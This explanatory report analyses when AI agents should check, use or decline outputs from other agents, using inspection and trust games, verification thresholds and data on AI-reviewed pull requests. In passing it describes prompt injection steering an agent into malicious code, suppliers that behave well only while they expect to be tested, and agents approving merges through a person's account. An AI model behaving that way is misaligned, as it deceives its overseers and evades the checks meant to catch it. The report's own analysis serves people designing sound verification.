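# Whether AI agents should act on unverified outputs from other agents

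## The choice an agent faces when another agent hands it a result

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as editing files, running code, searching the web and sending messages. Agents increasingly work from material that other agents produced. For example, a research agent may pass facts to a writing agent, or a coding agent may receive changes from another company's agent. The receiving agent must decide what to do with the result, often with no information about the agent that produced it.

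Suppose a coding agent maintains a software library, and a user has reported a bug in it. Another agent, which the coding agent has never worked with, sends a patch (a small set of code changes) and a note claiming that the patch fixes the bug and passes every test. The coding agent can merge the patch into the library without testing it, test it first, or reject it and fix the bug another way.

The *supplier* is the agent that produces an output, and the *relying agent* is the agent that must decide whether to use it. An output is *unverified* until the relying agent has checked it for itself. The patch therefore stays unverified even if the supplier really did run every test, because the note is another output from the supplier. It also stays unverified if a third agent approves it, because the relying agent would then be relying on the reviewer as well as the supplier.

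The agent can act on the result, check it or decline it. Acting brings the full benefit with no further work if the patch is good, but a bad patch can do far more harm than a good one would have done good, because a broken library breaks the programs that depend on it. Checking takes time and computing power whatever the result, and it seldom establishes for certain that the patch is good, because a test suite catches only the faults its author thought to test for. Declining avoids the potential harm but leaves the bug unfixed. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) gave language-model agents almost the same options in an experimental game about escaping from a locked room. An agent can pay a coin to work through a teammate's puzzle itself, stake its survival on the team's password as it stands, or pass. Passing is also risky, because the game eliminates one agent at random if nobody commits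 to a password.

### Honest error, low effort and deceit

A patch can be bad because of honest error or low effort. An honest error occurs when the supplier does the work properly but still gets it wrong, perhaps because it misread a function or relied on outdated documentation. Low effort means the supplier could have done better but saved money instead. An operator who pays for every model call can cut costs by using a cheaper model or skipping the test run, and the patch will look much the same to the agent receiving it.

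Deceit means that someone, not necessarily the supplier, put the flaw there on purpose or disguised the output to hide it. Clinton, deputy head of information security at the AI developer Anthropic, lists several threats in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. One is an agent that introduces a malicious change because an attacker has taken it over or steered it by prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the agent reads).

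The sociologist Bernard Barber drew a related distinction in 1983, later summarised by Niklas Luhmann, between failures of technical competence and failures of duty and motive. Honest error is a failure of competence, while low effort and deceit are both failures of duty and motive. But the difference between low effort and deceit matters a good deal to an agent deciding how to check a result. A supplier that skimps leaves faults wherever the work was hard, and an ordinary test has a fair chance of finding them. A supplier that deceives will put the fault where it expects no test, or will behave well for as long as it expects to be tested.

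The remedies also differ. A penalty for bad patches gives a lazy supplier a reason to take more care, but has no effect on one that was already doing its best. The relying agent sees only the bad patch and usually has to guess at the cause. Formal models do not always distinguish these causes either. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes accidents, in which an agent does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes, and a strategy that cooperates until its partner relaxes, then stops cooperating. It does not separately represent a supplier that merely cuts corners.

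### Two meanings of trust

Researchers use the word *trust* for at least two things. In much of economics and much research on multi-agent systems, trusting means making the cooperative choice in a game. In the trust game, for example, a player who takes a risk on a stranger counts as trusting. Perret and colleagues object that this definition confuses cooperation with one of its possible causes.

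The Tit-for-Tat strategy shows that an agent can cooperate fully in a way that it would be odd to call trust. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies its partner's previous move. It has to find out what that move was, so in a model where each check reduces a player's payoff, it accepts that loss in every round. Two Tit-for-Tat players who make no mistakes will cooperate for as long as the game lasts, but they will never stop checking each other. A coding agent that tests every patch from a supplier, and merges them all because they all pass, is in the same position.

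Perret and colleagues therefore measure trust by how often an agent skips a check that it would have to pay for. This requires no access to the agent's inner states, which are hard to read in a language model. Chen uses much the same measure but adjusts for the fact that some models check more than others regardless of partner. Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games, and counts as trust only the amount by which the model's checking rate falls below that version's.

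From here on, unless the text says otherwise, trust means acting on a supplier's output or behaviour without checking it. The word describes conduct and implies no feeling. It covers a coding agent that merges a patch from an unfamiliar supplier without reading it. Chen's measure leaves this case out because there is no history to compare.

The idea that trust saves effort comes from sociology. In *Vertrauen*, Luhmann (1968) called trust a mechanism for reducing social complexity. Dealing with other people opens up more possible outcomes than anyone can think through, and a person who trusts stops trying to. Perret and colleagues draw on this to describe trust as a shortcut. Once people trust someone, they accept some risk to save the time and effort of working out at every turn whether the other side will exploit them. Luhmann's idea concerned social life at large, and this much narrower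 version gives an observer something to count.

### Games, payoffs, equilibria and evolutionary models

Most of the theory on this subject uses game theory. A *game* is any situation in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The parties are called players, and a *strategy* is a player's complete rule for what to do. The patch is a game because the supplier chooses how much care to take, the coding agent chooses whether to merge, test or refuse, and neither controls the result alone. A *payoff* is a number for how good a result is for one player after subtracting the time, money and other resources used, including those used for any check. Payoffs need not be measured in money or reflect self-interest. An agent that works for a company, for example, may have payoffs that track the company's interests.

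An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It can be a poor result for everyone. Suppose that the supplier deals with the coding agent only once, that care takes effort, and that the supplier collects its reward as soon as the patch is merged. Skimping and refusing to merge then form an equilibrium, because the supplier would waste any extra care on a patch that nobody merges, and the coding agent would let in a bad patch if it merged. Both would be better off with a careful supplier and a coding agent that merges, as long as the reward is worth the effort. But if the coding agent merges without looking, the supplier does best to skimp.

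Reasoning of this kind usually assumes that players can work out their best reply, but an *evolutionary model* does not. Each member of a population follows some strategy, the members play, and higher-earning strategies spread because others copy them. In the version that Perret and colleagues use, an agent compares its earnings with another agent's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the further its own earnings fall behind. Poor strategies sometimes spread by chance, and agents occasionally try a strategy that nobody else is using. The model's output is the share of time for which each strategy prevails.

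Such a model can apply without any biological process. It fits AI agents to the extent that their operators copy configurations that do well and drop those that do badly. Finding out how closely real operators do this requires evidence from outside the model.

### How far agents already rely on each other's work

Software development gives the best view of current practice, because code platforms keep records. On GitHub, a contributor proposes changes as a *pull request*, which others can review before someone merges it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for reasonably popular projects. Of these, 61% received no review. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, and people alone reviewed 10%. People thus helped review roughly one in six of the agents' pull requests, and more than a quarter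 of their comments were commands to an agent.

In projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, 35% of those written by people went unreviewed, compared with 29% of those written by agents, so the lack of review can't all be attributed to AI. The larger difference was in who did the reviewing. People alone handled 25% of the reviewed pull requests written by people and 8% of those written by agents. Even when an agent's pull request has no review, the developer who started the agent may have read the patch before it was submitted.

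AI review of AI-written code has grown quickly. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found such reviews on 248,641 of the 2.8 million agent-written pull requests they identified, or 8.8%. The number rose from about a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to tens of thousands in the third. Their study did not cover human reviews, so people may have looked at many of these changes too.

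An AI review can now also decide whether a change goes in. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the company's Copilot assistant can submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires before a merge. The feature is in preview, and administrators have to switch it on. Agents that work through a person's account can approve changes without it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of a three-person engineering team at a start-up and found that 71 of 263 merges into the main code rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The records cannot show whether the lead had made the decision and the agent only passed it on. One small team over two weeks is little evidence of how common this arrangement is, but the case shows how hard it can be to tell, even from inside, whether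 a person checked anything.

### Why not check everything?

Such figures suggest that agents should check more, and there is good reason to. An agent that merges a bad patch passes the fault on to everything that builds on the library, including the work of other agents that have no reason to suspect it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling the same patch. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it may catch a mistake, but if an agent commits it without review, nobody notices a subtle mistake until the software fails in use. The paper makes a similar point about designs, where a wrong assumption does little harm during discussion but a good deal once agents have written code that depends on it.

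But the coding agent considers a stranger's patch because using it takes less work than writing one. If the agent puts as much work into checking the patch as it would into writing its own, it saves nothing. According to Chen, an agent that never trusts uses its resources on questions that are already settled and may never act at all. Clinton describes the same problem with human reviewers. Once most developers at Anthropic were running several agents at a time, the company could move only as fast as people could review code.

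An agent cannot check everything. Pranav V and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ken Thompson's argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that anyone who runs a program also relies on the compiler that translated it into machine code, and on the tools that produced the compiler, and cannot inspect that chain directly. Likewise, the coding agent that tests its patch relies on testing software and an operating system that came from someone else. Under any policy, an agent has to rely on some things it hasn't verified, and it can only choose which ones.

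How much an agent should check another agent's result depends on how often the supplier is right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much effort a check takes. Together these determine the threshold at which checking is worthwhile. It also matters whether the supplier behaves differently when it expects a check. Anthropic's practice, as Clinton describes it, falls between trusting every result and fully checking each one. Several agents review each pull request, people review regulated or critical code, and people also check a risk-weighted sample of the automated approvals. By the company's own count, the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial share for checks that take up no human reviewer's time, but they would have missed the other two thirds.

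## When a check is worth its cost

In the simplest case, the coding agent receives one patch from a supplier it will never deal with again, and a check always shows correctly whether the patch is good. The best choice then depends on four numbers: the supplier's reliability *h* (the probability that the patch is good), the benefit *b* from a good patch, the loss *l* from a bad one, and the cost *c* of a check. Both *b* and *l* are measured relative to declining the patch, which counts as zero.

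### Thresholds for a single decision

Merging the patch unchecked gains *b* with probability *h* and otherwise loses *l*, so it earns *hb* − (1 − *h*)*l* on average. This is above zero when *h* exceeds *l*/(*b* + *l*). Checking first earns *hb* − *c* on average, because the agent spends *c* on every check but merges only good patches. Checking is therefore better than merging unchecked when *c* is less than (1 − *h*)*l*, the average loss it prevents. It is better than declining the patch, which earns zero, when *c* is less than *hb*.

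Suppose *b* is 10, *l* is 40 and *c* is 2. An agent that cannot check should merge only if *h* is above 0.8. An agent that can check should decline if *h* is below 0.2, check if it is between 0.2 and 0.95, and merge without checking if it is above 0.95.

| Reliability *h* | Merge unchecked | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −35 | −1 | 0 | Decline |
| 0.50 | −15 | 3 | 0 | Check |
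| 0.90 | 5 | 7 | 0 | Check |
| 0.98 | 9 | 7.8 | 0 | Merge unchecked |

The check lets the agent use suppliers it would otherwise reject, even one that gets only three patches in ten right. It adds the most value at a reliability of 0.8, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between merging and declining. The gain there is 8 before subtracting the cost of the check, so a check that costs more than 8 is not worth running for any supplier. In general, the limit is *bl*/(*b* + *l*).

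The agent can stop checking once a supplier's reliability reaches 1 − *c*/*l*, where *c* is the cost of a check and *l* is the loss from a bad patch. This threshold doesn't depend on the benefit of a good patch. If the loss were 400 instead of 40, the agent should check any supplier less than 99.5% reliable. If it were 4, the agent could merge unchecked from any supplier above 50%. The agent's alternatives also matter. If it could write its own fix, worth 4 after the effort, a stranger's good patch would bring only 6 more, and a bad one would leave the agent 44 worse off. Without a check, the agent should then merge only if the stranger is at least 88% reliable.

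*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived thresholds of this kind for a doctor who can withhold treatment, test first, or treat without testing. Experience in medicine suggests that the arithmetic is easier than deciding what numbers to put into it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before treatment is worthwhile when no further test is available. Calculations put the figure at around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. The gap may come partly from error and partly from things the calculations left out, such as the regret a doctor feels after harming a healthy patient. In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%,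 still far below the 52.5% that the same people gave by intuition. A coding agent has a similar problem with *l*, since it seldom knows how many programs depend on its library or what a fault would do to them.

### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks miss some faults and reject some good work. Let *d* be the share of bad patches a check catches and *f* the share of good patches it rejects. An agent that follows the check's result earns *h*(1 − *f*)*b* − (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)*l* − *c*.

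If a supplier is right 90% of the time, merging its patches unchecked earns 5 on average. Using a check that rejects 5% of good patches raises this to 6.15 if the check catches 90% of bad patches, but lowers it to 4.15 if it catches only 40%. The weaker check prevents an average of 1.6 in harm, but running it subtracts 2 and rejecting good patches subtracts another 0.45. To break even with this supplier, a check has to catch about 61% of bad patches.

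A check that makes mistakes is worthwhile for a narrower range of suppliers. The perfect check was worthwhile for reliabilities between 0.2 and 0.95. The range is roughly 0.44 to 0.93 for the check that catches 90% of faults, and only 0.78 to 0.85 for the one that catches 40%. As de Rooij and colleagues explain for medical tests, a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Even if the weaker check were free, the agent should ignore it for a supplier that is more than 97% reliable, because so many of its alarms would be false that merging despite an alarm would be the better choice.

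The catch rate depends on both the test and the faults. It is lower for a deceitful supplier that knows what the test covers than for one that makes honest mistakes, and lower still if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the supplier.

An agent can often choose between a basic check and a better one that costs more. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for making this choice in a chain of agents. The better check is worth using if its extra cost is no more than the product of four quantities: the loss from a bad result, the probability that the input is bad, the improvement in the catch rate, and the probability that the agent doesn't spoil the result itself. In the patch example, raising the catch rate from 40% to 90% is worth up to 2. If the coding agent spoils 30% of merges through its own mistakes, the same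 improvement is worth only up to 1.4, because checking the input doesn't prevent those mistakes. The rule takes the quality of the input as given. In a long chain, each agent's checks change what the next one receives, so the comparison has to cover the whole chain.

The agent can also use a cheap check to decide when to run a stronger, more expensive one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a policy with two thresholds. The agent accepts the output if the cheap check's score is high, rejects it if the score is low, and runs the stronger check if the score is in between. The score takes the place of *h*, and the thresholds have the same form as before. If the agent can afford only a fixed number of checks, *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that it should first check the outputs where a check reduces error most. These may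 not be the outputs that look worst, because a check adds little if it is likely to fail on the same cases.

### A supplier that expects checks

So far *h* has been fixed. An agent that knows *h* and has the resources for every check has no reason to check only some of a supplier's patches, because if one check is worthwhile, all of them are. This changes when the supplier considers the chance of a check in deciding how careful to be.

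Game theorists call this situation the *inspection game*. Suppose the supplier earns *w* if the coding agent accepts its patch and nothing if the agent rejects it. Working carelessly saves the supplier *k*, which is less than *w*. Assume that a patch is good exactly when the supplier works carefully, and that checks are perfect. Neither never checking nor always checking is then an equilibrium. If the agent never checked, the supplier would always work carelessly, and if it always checked, the supplier would always work carefully and the agent would waste resources on checks that never found a bad patch.

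There is an equilibrium in which both sides act at random. The agent checks with probability *k*/*w*, so the pay the supplier can expect to lose by cheating equals the *k* it saves. The supplier cheats with probability *c*/*l*, so the harm the agent can expect to prevent by checking equals the cost of the check. Neither side then gains by switching. If *w* is 10, *k* is 2 and *c* is 5% of *l*, the agent checks 20% of patches and the supplier cheats on 5%.

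If the saving from cutting corners doubles to 4, the supplier still cheats on 5% of patches, but the agent checks 40% of them instead of 20%. If the supplier cheated more than 5% of the time, every check would be worth its cost, so the agent would check everything and the supplier would no longer gain by cheating. The cheating rate therefore depends on the agent's costs, while the checking rate depends on the supplier's. Lowering the cost of a check, *c*, reduces cheating without increasing checking. If *c* fell from 2 to 1 with the saving at its original value of 2, the supplier would cheat on 2.5% of patches and the agent would still check 20%.

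If a careful supplier still gets 10% of its patches wrong, its reliability is at most 0.9, below the 0.95 at which the agent can stop checking. The agent therefore checks every patch, and the supplier has no opportunity to cheat. A supplier has more opportunity to cheat when its honest work is reliable enough to go unchecked.

Letting the agent check the supplier's work doesn't remove the equilibrium in which the supplier always cuts corners and the agent always declines the work. This is true even if checking is free, because the agent gains no more by checking work that is always bad than by declining it.

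People in laboratory experiments don't behave quite as the theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. Each theft earned the thief 5 points, and the penalty for being caught was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspection from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%, but both fell. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits on how well people reason about each other.

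In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) used a workplace version of the game, in which an employer withholds the wage of an employee caught shirking. For a single round, theory predicted that employers would inspect 75% of the time and employees would shirk 75% of the time. Employers inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only 46% of the time. Shirking may have been lower than predicted partly because the same people played many rounds, so good behaviour could benefit them later. When employers could also give bonuses without inspecting first, shirking fell to 15%.

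*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) finds that in an evolutionary model of the game with a very large population, cheating and checking rise and fall in turn. Widespread cheating makes inspection profitable, inspection reduces cheating, inspectors then stop checking, and cheating returns. The average rates over a cycle are the same as in the equilibrium, so a larger penalty still has no effect on cheating in the long run.

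Penalty size does affect crime in smaller populations. In simulations of 1,000 potential offenders and 100 inspectors, very heavy penalties usually ended with no offenders at all. Crime rises and falls in a cycle, and under these penalties it falls so close to zero that chance can remove the last few offenders. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime had the same result for a different reason, and penalties in between were the least effective. But players in these simulations only copy strategies that someone is already using, so cheating can't return once it has died out. Operators of AI agents keep trying new configurations, and one of those could easily bring it back.

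### Running the supplier before relying on it

An agent can sometimes check the supplier instead of the output. If the supplier is a program whose code is available, the relying agent can run a copy and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other player before choosing its own move.

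In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting Bobble's AI assistant manage it. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble, the company, share a profit of $50,000. If it isn't, Bobble takes all $150,000. If Alice can't simulate the assistant, Bobble would very probably cheat, so she declines and both earn nothing. But if Bobble shares some of the source code, Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm.

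This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly otherwise. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The 7% is again *c*/*l* from the inspection game, here $7,000 divided by $100,000. If simulation cost half as much, Bobble would cheat 3.5% of the time, and Alice would simulate just as often. The bad equilibrium, in which Alice walks away without simulating, also remains possible.

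Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, letting one player simulate the other at a low enough cost makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both, apart from some special cases involving ties. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two people could run a successful business together, and one of them would keep her share in a password-protected account. If the other can simulate her, he can find out the password and steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to go into business with him, so both lose. A supplier that lets customers run a copy of it takes a similar risk with any secrets the copy could reveal.

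The results also rest on strong assumptions. The program that Alice tests must be the one that later handles her money, and it must not be able to tell a test from real use. Kovařík and colleagues expect the second condition to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. They also assume that simulation reveals the other player's exact action, including any random choices. But a language model's output usually involves some randomness, so the copy might write a good patch and the original a bad one. Testing the patch itself avoids all three problems, although the supplier may still have written it with the test in mind.

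### Checking a sample

In both games the relying agent checks only some of the time, and it can do better by committing to a rate in advance. Suppose the coding agent announces that it will test a random 20% of patches, or very slightly more, and the supplier believes it. The supplier no longer gains by cheating, so it takes care every time. The coding agent then earns about 9.6 per patch, compared with 7.5 in the equilibrium without commitment, even though it checks no more often. But because the checks never find anything, it is tempting to drop them. A rule in the merging software that requires the checks helps only if suppliers can see that it exists and is still switched on.

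A fixed number of checks is harder to use well. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and whose opponent sees each inspection. If there is one check for two patches, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating successfully, the inspector should check the first patch with probability 1/3 and otherwise check the second. When the inspector can commit to the random schedule, the opponent behaves as long as any inspections remain, but can cheat without risk after the last one. A coding agent with a limited number of checks should therefore hide how many are left, or decide at random whether to check each patch so that there is never a known last check.

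A sample can also show whether a supplier cheats at all. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes random audits of a company that runs language models for customers and may not be running them as promised. In its example, the company cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit detects a dishonest response 1% of the time and never flags an honest one. About 3,000 audits are enough to catch the company with 95% probability, whether it answers a million requests or a billion. If audits detected every dishonest response, 29 would be enough.

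But these audits can expose a cheating supplier without catching every bad output, and customers will have used many bad responses by the time the supplier is caught. Audits also work poorly against rare cheating. If the company cheated on one request in 10,000, the same audits would have to cover about three million requests. A small sample is unlikely to catch a saboteur who needs to get only one bad patch through.

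Some evidence suggests that spot checks influence language-model agents. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tested agents that gave explanations containing claims an auditor could check. A few random checks kept safety outcomes close to those under full audits. The paper attributes this mainly to the claims being checkable at all, and reports no sharp threshold in the number of audits.

When agents' pay depends on audits, auditing very rarely can also make that pay less predictable. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested audit rates from 5% to 100% in a scheme that scales up each audited payment to make up for the unaudited ones, so a 5% rate multiplies each audited payment by twenty. Moderately sparse audits saved money and kept payments fairly stable, but very sparse ones made payments erratic and left some rounds with no information. The study held the agents'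 reports fixed, so it shows how much luck affects their pay but not whether they would have behaved worse under sparser audits.

### What happens when many users decide how much to check

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, use the same measure of trust as Perret and colleagues, a reduced rate of checking, in a model with two populations. The parties that check are users of AI systems, and their suppliers are the developers. Each developer always provides a safe system or always provides an unsafe one. A user can follow one of five strategies:

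- adopt every time without checking;
- never adopt;
- play Tit-for-Tat, which means adopting at first, checking every round, and then responding to what the developer did in the round before;
- play Tit-for-Tat until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then keep adopting and check only one round in four;
- play Tit-for-Tat until the developer has been unsafe three times in a row, then stop adopting and check only one round in four.

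A pair plays ten rounds. In the main simulations, the user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 from adoption, and safety reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5. Developers also incur an outside penalty for unsafe systems that users adopt, whether or not the user checked.

Bashir and colleagues use replicator dynamics to identify three stable outcomes. In the first, users refuse unsafe systems, which is stable whenever such systems do net harm. In the second, all users adopt unsafe systems, which is stable if these still bring some benefit and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, all users adopt safe systems without checking, which is stable when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. The first and third can be stable under the same conditions, so the result can depend on where the population starts.

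Checking matters most when the penalty is too small by itself to keep developers building safe systems. With a penalty of 0.1, developers still moved quickly to safe systems when the checking cost was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users gave up checking, developers took advantage, and users then stopped adopting the systems.

The safe outcome held at higher checking costs when the players learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Most developers stayed safe at a checking cost of 1, and safety collapsed only at a cost of 2, which is half the value of a safe system. When the players experimented more, 56% of developers stayed safe even at a cost of 2, because experimentation kept some users checking.

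Much of this could apply to agents that exchange work, but the numbers would be different. In the model, the harm from an unsafe system is a fifth of the benefit from a safe one, while in the earlier example the harm from a bad patch is four times the benefit from a good one. A coding agent that tests a patch before merging it also avoids the harm altogether, whereas a user who meets an unsafe developer suffers the harm in the first round, and the check only protects later rounds. Agents that deal with strangers may also have no outside penalty to deter cheating, unless a platform or an operator imposes one. The model also leaves out developers that behave well until users relax and then start cheating, because no developer in it ever changes its conduct.

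The incentive to leave checking to others probably carries over to agents. When most developers are safe, users who never check earn more than users who do, but developers stay safe partly because some users check. If agents copy whichever configuration earns the most, they will tend to stop checking, until too few of them check to make cheating unprofitable.

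## Trust games with strangers, and why trust can die out

Spot checks keep suppliers careful only where someone has the resources to run them. If an agent meets a supplier only once and a check would take too many resources, it can only use the output or decline it. Economists study this choice with the *trust game*, in which one player decides whether to make itself vulnerable to a second player, who then decides whether to honour or exploit that trust. The first player has no way to check, so going ahead always counts as trust.

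### A single deal

*The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2015) describes a version of the trust game with dollar payoffs. The relying agent first decides whether to trust the supplier. If it declines, the game ends. If it trusts the supplier, the supplier chooses whether to work honestly or cheat.

| Outcome | Relying agent gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
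| No trust | $5 | $5 |
| Trust honoured | $10 | $15 |
| Trust exploited | $0 | $25 |

We can predict what self-interested players will do by working backwards from the last move. Once trusted, the supplier can get $25 by cheating or $15 by working honestly, so it cheats. The relying agent foresees this and declines, because it would get $0 by trusting the supplier and gets $5 by declining. Both end up with $5, although both would prefer the honest deal. A promise from the supplier makes no difference, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

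An agent should go ahead if the chance that the supplier works honestly is above one half. This is the earlier threshold *l*/(*b* + *l*), with the benefit *b* and the loss *l* both equal to $5.

The players share $25 whether or not the supplier cheats, so cheating only moves money from one to the other. A bad patch is worse because it destroys value. In a more general version of the game, each player gains *r*, a number between 0 and 1, if the agent trusts the supplier and the supplier honours that trust. If the supplier exploits it, the supplier gains 1 and the agent loses 1. Both get nothing if the agent declines. Cheating then cuts the total from 2*r* to zero, and the agent gains on average by trusting only if more than 1/(1 + *r*) of suppliers are honest, which is 62.5% when *r* is 0.6.

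### How people played it

People do not behave as the backward reasoning predicts. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) ran a version of the game in which players could choose how much to trust. According to EconPort's teaching summary of the same name, they gave $10 each to 32 pairs of students. One student in each pair could send any part of the $10 to the other. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner then chose how much to send back. Each pair played only once and in complete anonymity, so reputation, contracts and the threat of revenge could not affect their choices.

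Self-interested players would send nothing, but 30 of the 32 sent something. They sent $5.16 on average, and five sent all $10. Of the 28 partners who received more than the smallest amount, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and about as many returned more than the sender had given up. Senders lost about 50 cents on average, although those who sent $5 got back an average of $7.17 and those who sent all $10 got back $10.20. Only about half a dozen people chose each of those amounts.

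In a second round of the experiment, 28 new pairs first read a summary of what the earlier pairs had done, which included no information about their own partners. Senders gave slightly more than before, $5.36 on average, and got back $6.46, so they now made a profit. The increase in the amount sent could have been due to chance, and the evidence that partners returned more was weak.

Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that senders lost money on average in many later experiments, as they had in the first round. They suggest that people who trusted purely as an investment would be making a bad one. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 repetitions of the experiment with more than 23,000 participants and found that people send less to a simulated partner than to a human one, so the generosity of the 1995 students may not extend to machines.

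An artificial player does not have to share the human habit. In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) trained a program to play the sender by trial and error. They first worked out what it should learn. If the partner is no less generous when sent more, the sender should send everything when the probability of a return, times the fraction returned, times the multiplier, exceeds 1, and nothing otherwise.

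The program learned to do this. When the money was tripled and the partner returned half of it half the time, the product was 0.75 and the program learned to send nothing. When the partner returned all of it half the time, the product was 1.5 and the program learned to send everything. The students in the first round of 1995 returned about 90 cents for each dollar sent. A program that met such partners, and treated all amounts alike, would learn to stop trusting. Language models, which learned from human writing, may behave differently from both the students and the program. Experiments on them are described later in this report.

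### A population of trusters and suppliers

A learning program adapts to suppliers whose behaviour stays the same. But suppliers can also change, especially if their operators copy whatever earns the most. Abbass and colleagues model this with a trust game for any number of players, each of which follows one of three strategies:

- A *truster* always hands over one unit of value, which the suppliers share equally.
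- A *trustworthy supplier* returns R1 times what it received and keeps the same amount for itself.
- An *untrustworthy supplier* returns nothing and keeps R2 times what it received.

The model requires 1 < R1 < R2 < 2R1. Trusters profit from trustworthy suppliers because R1 is above 1, but a supplier earns more by cheating because R2 is above R1. Honest work creates more total value than cheating because R2 is below 2R1.

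Let *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ be the shares of trusters, trustworthy suppliers and untrustworthy suppliers in a very large population. Their payoffs are:

- trusters: *f*₁ = R1 × *y*₂/(*y*₂ + *y*₃) − 1
- trustworthy suppliers: *f*₂ = R1 × *y*₁/(*y*₂ + *y*₃)
- untrustworthy suppliers: *f*₃ = R2 × *y*₁/(*y*₂ + *y*₃)

A truster's payoff depends on what fraction of suppliers is trustworthy. A supplier's payoff depends on how many trusters there are for each supplier.

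The shares change according to the replicator dynamics, under which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average, *F*:

- d*y*₁/d*t* = *y*₁(*f*₁ − *F*)
- d*y*₂/d*t* = *y*₂(*f*₂ − *F*)
- d*y*₃/d*t* = *y*₃(*f*₃ − *F*)

where *F* = *y*₁[(2R1 − 1)*y*₂ + (R2 − 1)*y*₃]/(*y*₂ + *y*₃).

In a finite group, total wealth is highest when one player is a trustworthy supplier and everyone else is a truster. With 100 players and an R1 of 6, that group would earn 1,089 in total. But a group of only untrustworthy suppliers is an equilibrium, even though everyone earns zero. A player that switched to trusting would lose its unit, and one that became trustworthy would still earn zero because there would be no trusters to hand it anything.

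### Why a few untrustworthy suppliers are enough

If R1 = 6, R2 = 8 and no supplier is untrustworthy, the population settles at 5/11 trusters and 6/11 trustworthy suppliers. A truster then earns 6 − 1 = 5 and a supplier earns 6 × 5/6 = 5, so neither has a reason to copy the other. In general, the share of trusters at this fixed point is (R1 − 1)/(2R1 − 1).

If a single untrustworthy supplier joins, it earns 8 × 5/6, or about 6.7, while everyone else earns 5, so others start to copy it. As long as any trusters remain, an untrustworthy supplier earns a third more than a trustworthy one. The ratio of untrustworthy to trustworthy suppliers therefore always rises, with a growth rate of *f*₃ − *f*₂, which equals (R2 − R1)*y*₁/(*y*₂ + *y*₃).

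As suppliers become less trustworthy, each truster gets less back. Trusters start to earn less than suppliers and begin to copy them. When fewer than one supplier in six is trustworthy, a truster gets back less than the unit it hands over, while suppliers of both kinds still earn something. From then on, the number of trusters can only fall, until none are left.

The table shows the payoffs for several mixtures, which illustrate the stages and do not come from a single run of the model.

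| Trusters | Trustworthy suppliers | Untrustworthy suppliers | Truster earns | Trustworthy supplier earns | Untrustworthy supplier earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.8 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | – | 0 | 0 |

The number of trusters can recover for a while if they are scarce and most suppliers are still trustworthy, because a truster then earns more than a supplier. But untrustworthy suppliers can take more when there are more trusters, so their numbers grow faster.

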